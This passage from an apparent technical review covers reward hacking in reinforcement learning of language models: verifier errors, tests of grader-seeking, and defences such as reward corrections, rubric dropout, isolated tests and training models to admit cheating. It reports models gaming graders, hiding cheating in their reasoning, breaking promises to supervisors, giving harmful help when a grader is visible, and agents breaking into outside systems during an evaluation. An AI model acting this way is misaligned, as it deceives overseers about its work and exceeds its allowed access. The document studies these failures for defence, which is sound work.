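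The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten reports that Hacker-Opus refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but that the researchers could get such help from it by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader visible. Qi and colleagues say that the model's misalignment was very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural evaluations.

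The 2025 study had found sabotage well outside the training tasks, so the two Anthropic results differ in how far misconduct spread. Astral Codex Ten discusses several possible reasons. The model may see cheating as a legitimate way to get through its training, and so have no reason to behave badly in general. Evans's model similarly treated writing insecure code as legitimate when it was for a class. The writer Nostalgebraist suggests that quick habits, such as a style of writing, carry over to ordinary use, while long plans to reach a goal do not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from looser rubric-based graders, which it can only flatter. On that view, models treat people like rubric-based graders, so their misconduct towards users is subtler. The two studies also used different models and environments, so comparing their results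 cannot show which explanation is right.

Another limitation of comparing Hacker-Opus with its earlier version is that the training not only taught the model to cheat but also gave it a lot of practice at completing difficult tasks. A matching run on repaired environments, like the control in the Olmo experiment, could separate the two effects. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude only that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for real incidents.

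### Testing whether a model follows its grader

If misconduct depends on whether a task looks graded, it would help to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this dependence *reward-seeking*. It differs from cheating because a model can cheat out of a narrow habit without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

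The researchers measured it by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs.

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents describing a grader that rewards one harmless style of Python code and users who prefer another. A second set of documents reversed these preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used a given style.

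The *grader gap* is the difference between the two counts:

gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it and users do not) − (rate when users want it and the grader does not)

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both. The documents describe a grader whose preference conflicts with another party's, because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it and follow it to please them.

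Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training for OpenAI's o3. They compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed little.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

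| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion barely changed the late checkpoint's behaviour, because it already broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept the promise in most runs. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Such a model could look honest in an evaluation that appears to reward honesty and still break promises elsewhere.

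The test also gave higher readings for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. On short Python tasks, the average gap was 86 points for the trained version of GPT-OSS-120B and 33 for the unmodified version. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the result links the test to the studies of generalisation.

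The o3 result comes from a single run of one model family, and the checkpoints are not the version that OpenAI released. The test is hard to extend to other models. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek rewards or that the implanted belief had no effect. The method can also miss a known preference. A model they had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because the training had been too weak.

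A small study that found no gap on Olmo 3 would not refute the o3 result. The researchers would first have to show that the model remembered the implanted belief during the tasks, and that their method could detect a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader. Even then, the result would concern Olmo's training, which may have rewarded attention to the grader less than OpenAI's did.

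*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the model mentioned being evaluated about twice as often after roughly three more weeks of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model can recognize a test without pursuing its reward, but it has to detect a grader before its misconduct can depend on one being present.

### What behaviour reveals about motive

Researchers often infer a model's motive from the reasoning it writes before it acts, but that reasoning is an incomplete record. In tests for reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Written reasoning can also mislead. Golechha and colleagues found that models they trained with a KL penalty for departing from the starting policy learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly.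 A developer who searched the reasoning for signs of cheating would have missed many of these cases.

The same caution applies to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was observed, but the agents' motive is a matter of interpretation. METR judged in its August 2026 report that they were mainly trying to understand how their scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

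In a simulation based on the incident, Hacker-Opus also attacked outside systems, and it did try to get the answer key. The simulation shows that training on exploitable environments can produce this kind of attack, but not that such training caused the real one, since similar actions can have different purposes and origins. The purpose matters for prevention because keeping the answer key out of reach removes the target for an agent seeking the answers, but an agent trying to find out how it is scored may probe any system that might hold that information.

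## Making verifiers and training more reliable

No single remedy fixes all the verifier errors described so far. Rechecking rejected answers recovers correct ones but gives the policy a second verifier to exploit. Correcting for random errors does not fix errors that the policy can trigger. Developers therefore need to know which kind of error they have before choosing a remedy, but most published tests cover only one kind.

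### Rechecking rejected answers

Many of the answers that rule-based checkers reject are correct, so Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion weights, to re-examine only the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV raised the trained policy's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. With the hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues tested, the gain was 2.3 points and training took 25.7% longer.

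The gain depends on how many wrong answers the second model accepts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the rules accept 250 of those and no wrong ones. The second model then receives the remaining 50 correct answers and all 700 wrong ones. If it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, it recovers 45 correct answers but also accepts 70 wrong ones.

| | Rules alone | With the second model |
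|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 83.3% | 98.3% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 10% |
| Youden's J | 0.833 | 0.883 |

J rises only slightly, and if the second model accepted 20% of the wrong answers, J would fall to 0.783. When the rules make no false positives, rechecking raises J only if

second model's FPR < rules' FNR × second model's TPR

which is 15% in this example. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study of TinyV does not give its false-positive rate, so a developer cannot tell from the published results whether it meets this condition on new data.

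Rechecking also exposes the second model to attack, because an empty answer always fails the rules and so always reaches the model. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a policy learned to exploit a hybrid verifier of this kind by answering with a single brace.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, the training software can correct the rewards without changing the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two such corrections for random errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

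The *backward correction* starts from the average reward. A correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so

average observed reward = FPR + J × true reward

where the true reward is 1 or 0. Solving for the true reward gives

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR)/J

With an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20, J is 0.70. An accepted answer then receives (1 − 0.10)/0.70 = 1.286, and a rejected one receives (0 − 0.10)/0.70 = −0.143. The averages come out as intended:

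correct answer: 0.80 × 1.286 + 0.20 × (−0.143) = 1

wrong answer: 0.10 × 1.286 + 0.90 × (−0.143) = 0

Any individual reward can still be wrong, and dividing by J magnifies the error. The difference between the rewards for acceptance and rejection is 1.43 here, but it would be 5 if J were 0.2.

The *forward correction* needs only the FNR. It multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by FNR if the verifier accepted the answer and by FNR − 1 if the verifier rejected it. In this example, those weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is zero for a correct answer and −J, here −0.70, for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct answers become more likely because the probabilities have to sum to 1.

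### Whether GRPO cancels the correction

One objection to the backward correction is that GRPO cancels it. The correction changes every reward by the same linear formula, and GRPO undoes any such change when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In a group of eight answers with two accepted, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the rewards are the original 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.286 and −0.143.

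Cai and colleagues make the same point in their appendix, and their software avoids the problem by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, it subtracts the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number. The subtraction still removes the FPR term, leaving the ordinary difference between an answer's observed reward and the average for the other answers, multiplied by 1/J. By default, then, the backward correction only gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which was very light in these experiments.

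The forward correction changes more, because the software doesn't subtract the group average by default. If the verifier rejects all eight answers, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction gives each answer a weight of −0.8 and makes all of them less likely.

The theory gives no reason to expect a large benefit from either correction. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, so under the same assumptions, the average update from uncorrected rewards already points in the right direction and is J times as large as it would be with correct rewards. But the measured differences were large. In one test, the FPR was 0.20, and the FNR was 0.05 or 0.45 depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9%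 with the forward one. In another test, uncorrected training lowered a Llama model's score on a set of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, while both corrections kept it at about 74%.

Part of the benefit probably comes from no longer dividing by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO gives a lone accepted answer in a group of eight 2.65 times the advantage of an accepted answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, the ratio is 1.75. Lone acceptances are common on hard problems, where many of them are false positives. Cai and colleagues do not include a variant that drops the division but leaves the rewards uncorrected, which would separate the two effects.

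### Estimating the error rate during training

The forward correction requires the FNR, which changes as the policy changes. Cai and colleagues estimate it at every step by sending a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV. If the rules accept 250 answers and reject 750, TinyV receives about 75. If it overturns five of those rejections, scaling up by ten gives an estimated 50 false negatives and an FNR of 50/(250 + 50), or 16.7%. The software then averages this estimate with earlier ones, giving the new one a weight of 0.1.

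The method assumes that the rules never accept a wrong answer and that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a rejection. If two of the five reversals were mistakes, the true FNR would be about 10.7%. Errors of this size may not matter much, since the forward correction gave similar results when the researchers supplied wrong values between 0.1 and 0.3. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates.

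The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks after training with a real rule-based checker. For the last two columns, TinyV rechecked a sample of the rejections.

| Model | Before training | Rules | Language model as judge | Rules and rechecking | Rules, rechecking and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
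| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Rechecking alone did worse than the rules on three of the four models, unlike in the study by Xu and colleagues. One difference is that rechecking here covered only about a tenth of the rejections, so it could recover few correct answers. Rechecking with the forward correction beat the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points and used about 8,000 calls to TinyV for the smallest Qwen model. More than four fifths of that model's gain came from two AIME exams with a total of 60 problems. When each model had eight attempts per problem, the corrected version beat the rules on two models and did slightly worse on the other two.

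Both corrections assume random errors. If a judge approves every answer that contains a certain phrase, a wrong answer with the phrase still receives 1.286, the same as a correct answer that the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an error that the policy could exploit. They also report that the forward correction failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

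### Reducing false positives

Better tests remove some false positives from programming tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's MBPP experiment would remove about half of the rewards for wrong programs. On real software, most model-written tests rejected the correct patch. Rajan used an automated loop that ran candidate repairs in an isolated container, and it fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Neither result shows that better tests would improve the trained policy, and Zhang's policies had lost little accuracy from the faulty tests.

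The closest equivalent for judges is to train them on outputs that fool them. After their policies collapsed in five of ten runs, Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that their judge wrongly approved and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and that the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. The median fell only from 168 to 40, so much of the drop in the average came from the runs that would otherwise have collapsed. A fresh search still found strings that the new judges accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong, which reduced its approval of empty responses to 0.1%, but they did not train a policy against it.

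Some loopholes disappear if the verifier tests something closer to the real goal. In the logic benchmark where models listed labels instead of finding a rule, Helff and colleagues also checked each answer on an equivalent version of the puzzle, where a real rule still works but a memorised list does not. With this check as the reward, the policy's reward stayed close to its true performance. *VeriGate* instead limits when an exploitable verifier is used. It consults the process reward model only if every answer in the group fails the outcome check, which avoided the collapse seen when that model's scores were the only reward. Both solutions depend on the task.

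Ensembles are more general, but they are weaker because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that in Kohli's study, better ways of combining the nine judges closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. Another method, which accounts for shared causes of error, beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two known tricks. Neither study used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

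A verifier can also give the right score for the wrong reason. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a model for writing mathematical proofs, relies on a verifier that lists a proof's faults as well as scoring it. If training rewarded only accurate scores, this verifier could learn to invent faults in proofs that deserve a low score. A second verifier therefore checks whether the listed faults are real, and its verdict affects the first verifier's reward. This makes the criticisms more trustworthy, but it does less to keep the first verifier from scoring flawed proofs too highly, because the second verifier checks only the faults that the first one lists.

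### Auditing the policy and deciding when to stop

A verifier that is too expensive to grade every output can still audit samples during training, as GPT-4o did for Huang and colleagues. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o mini as the rubric judge. Every 20 steps, they had the new policy answer separate questions and graded the answers with both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. The audit used different rubrics from training, so it could also reveal a policy that had learned to satisfy the training criteria without answering well.

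On the medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. This divergence is better evidence than the gap between the scores, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone would not make its scores fall while the other judge's rose. Claude could still have become less accurate as the policy's style changed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by using three frontier judges from different model families.

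A developer who saves regular checkpoints can stop training once the two scores have moved apart over several audits, and return to the checkpoint with the best audited score. On the science questions, that checkpoint scored 67.5%, compared with an average of 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. The best of many checkpoints will look slightly better than it is because some of its lead is luck. The final measurement therefore needs questions that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

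Stopping training preserves what the policy has learned but prevents further learning. If training continues, an occasional accurate reward may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, Egashira's team had to use a perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

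### Removing rubric criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout so that training can continue for longer. At each step, the software removes a random share of each question's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. Within a step, the same criteria apply to all responses to a question, so the responses remain comparable. The judge still grades each response against the whole rubric, so the method requires no extra judging.

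Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout makes it harder for the policy to exploit a single criterion, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Suppose one response beats its group on a criterion worth 5 points, and another beats it on five criteria worth 1 point each. With the full rubric, both lead by 5 points. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2.5 points on average, but the first response's lead is always either 0 or 5, while the second's is usually between 1 and 4. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. The trick still earns a reward on average, so dropout would probably slow exploitation rather than prevent it.

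The table shows scores from the stronger judge, with "late" meaning the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and task | Peak, full rubric | Late, full rubric | Peak, half dropped | Late, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medical | 27.9% | 23.2% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 63.4% | 43.7% |
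| 1.7B, medical | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Dropout usually reduced the decline, but every policy still got worse after its peak. In all six cases, stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a better policy than training past the peak with dropout. Early stopping and dropout can be combined, but dropout would add little because the peaks were so similar with and without it.

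Most settings had only one run. In the exception, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, the second run had a late score of 23.1%, no better than the 23.2% with the full rubric. The 7-point gain on science questions is larger than the variation between runs, but some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

If several criteria cover the same thing, removing one has little effect. With three equivalent criteria and a 50% chance of dropping each, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups similarly worded criteria and removes each group together. In the researchers' main comparison, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain was again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, although ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher there in an earlier pair of runs.

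### Keeping the tests away from the agent

Developers can prevent tampering by running the original tests in a fresh environment, as Dan and colleagues do, and by keeping reference solutions out of the agent's environment. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs without lowering the success rate. A program written only for the known test cases can still pass when the tests are isolated from the agent.

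Developers also have to keep examples of cheating out of the training data. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models collapsed after training on data with a small share of cheating examples, and filtering the examples by true performance removed the inherited cheating. Telling a model that an exploit is permitted may limit how far the misconduct spreads, but the model can still use the exploit.

Wu and Tang instead acted on the model's internal activity. They compared how a model represents sentences that describe shortcuts and sentences that do not, which gave them a measure of how strongly an output reflects shortcut-taking. Gupta and Joshi report that reducing the advantage of outputs that scored high on this measure cut Phi-4-mini's cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The change also raised the model's success rate on programming problems from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same activity only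 during text generation left the cheating rate at 72.3%. The method needs access to the model's internals, and Wu and Tang tested it on one exploit.

### Training a model to admit that it cheated

If some exploits will always remain, a developer may at least want to know when a model uses one. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to acknowledge in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before an answer, when a cue in the prompt had influenced it. They used multiple-choice questions with cues that always pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When a cue changed the model's answer but the reasoning did not mention it, another model edited the reasoning to admit the influence. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the edited examples,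 a method they call *verbalization fine-tuning*.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward. On 90% of the questions, the model earned the reward by choosing the wrong answer that the cue indicated. The table shows the results for five kinds of cue that they had left out of the fine-tuning.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Followed the cue | Admitted it when it did | Followed it without admitting it |
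|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% or more | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 99% or more | 1% | 99% |
| To admit the influence of cues | 99% or more | 94% | 6% |

Verbalization fine-tuning made almost all of the cheating visible to someone who reads the reasoning, but did not reduce it. Accuracy on questions without cues ended at about 63%, compared with 65% for the model without the extra training.

The test was favourable in one respect, because the reward did not discourage the model from mentioning that it had followed a cue. Suppose a developer added a monitor that withholds the reward from any answer whose reasoning mentions cheating. On a problem that the policy solves in 30% of honest attempts, an honest attempt would earn 0.3 on average, a cheat mentioned in the reasoning would earn 0, and an unmentioned cheat would earn 1. Training would therefore favour hidden cheating, and the reasoning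 would look cleaner but be less informative, because a clean chain of thought could mean either that the policy was honest or that it had learned not to mention the cheat.

As of September 2026, OpenAI hides the chain of thought from its graders so that clean-looking reasoning earns no direct reward. But this means graders cannot use evidence of cheating that appears only in the reasoning. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert the developer, as long as its findings do not affect the reward.

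### What studies should report

Many of the uncertainties in this field come from missing measurements. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol, whose main items are as follows.

- *The verifier:* its version and settings, including how it extracts answers, and the grader used for the final evaluation.
- *Its errors:* the FPR and FNR, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Researchers should test false positives and false negatives separately, and try to fool any model-based verifier.
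- *The training run:* a trusted measure of performance beside the reward, results for both the best and the final checkpoint, success rates for one and for several attempts, and the variation between runs.
- *The evaluation:* more than one model family, baselines with random and format-only rewards, and benchmarks newer than the model.
- *The data:* audited reference answers, and public release of the verdicts and code.

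The margin of error matters when a verifier's mistakes are rare. If a verifier accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

Most of the evidence also comes from similar models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

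| Remedy | Errors it was tested against | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecking rejected answers | False negatives of rule-based checkers | The second model's false positives often go unreported |
| Correcting rewards or updates | Random and format-dependent errors, and errors of real checkers | No test against exploitable errors |
| Training judges on deceptive outputs | Known strings that fool the judge | One pairing of policy and judge |
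| Combining judges | Mistakes that judges share | No test in training |
| Rubric dropout | Undeserved credit from a rubric judge | Mostly single runs, all with Qwen3 models |
| Isolating the tests | Tampering by agents | Mostly tested on finished models |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | Unacknowledged use of cues | One small model, and no penalty for admitting the cheat |
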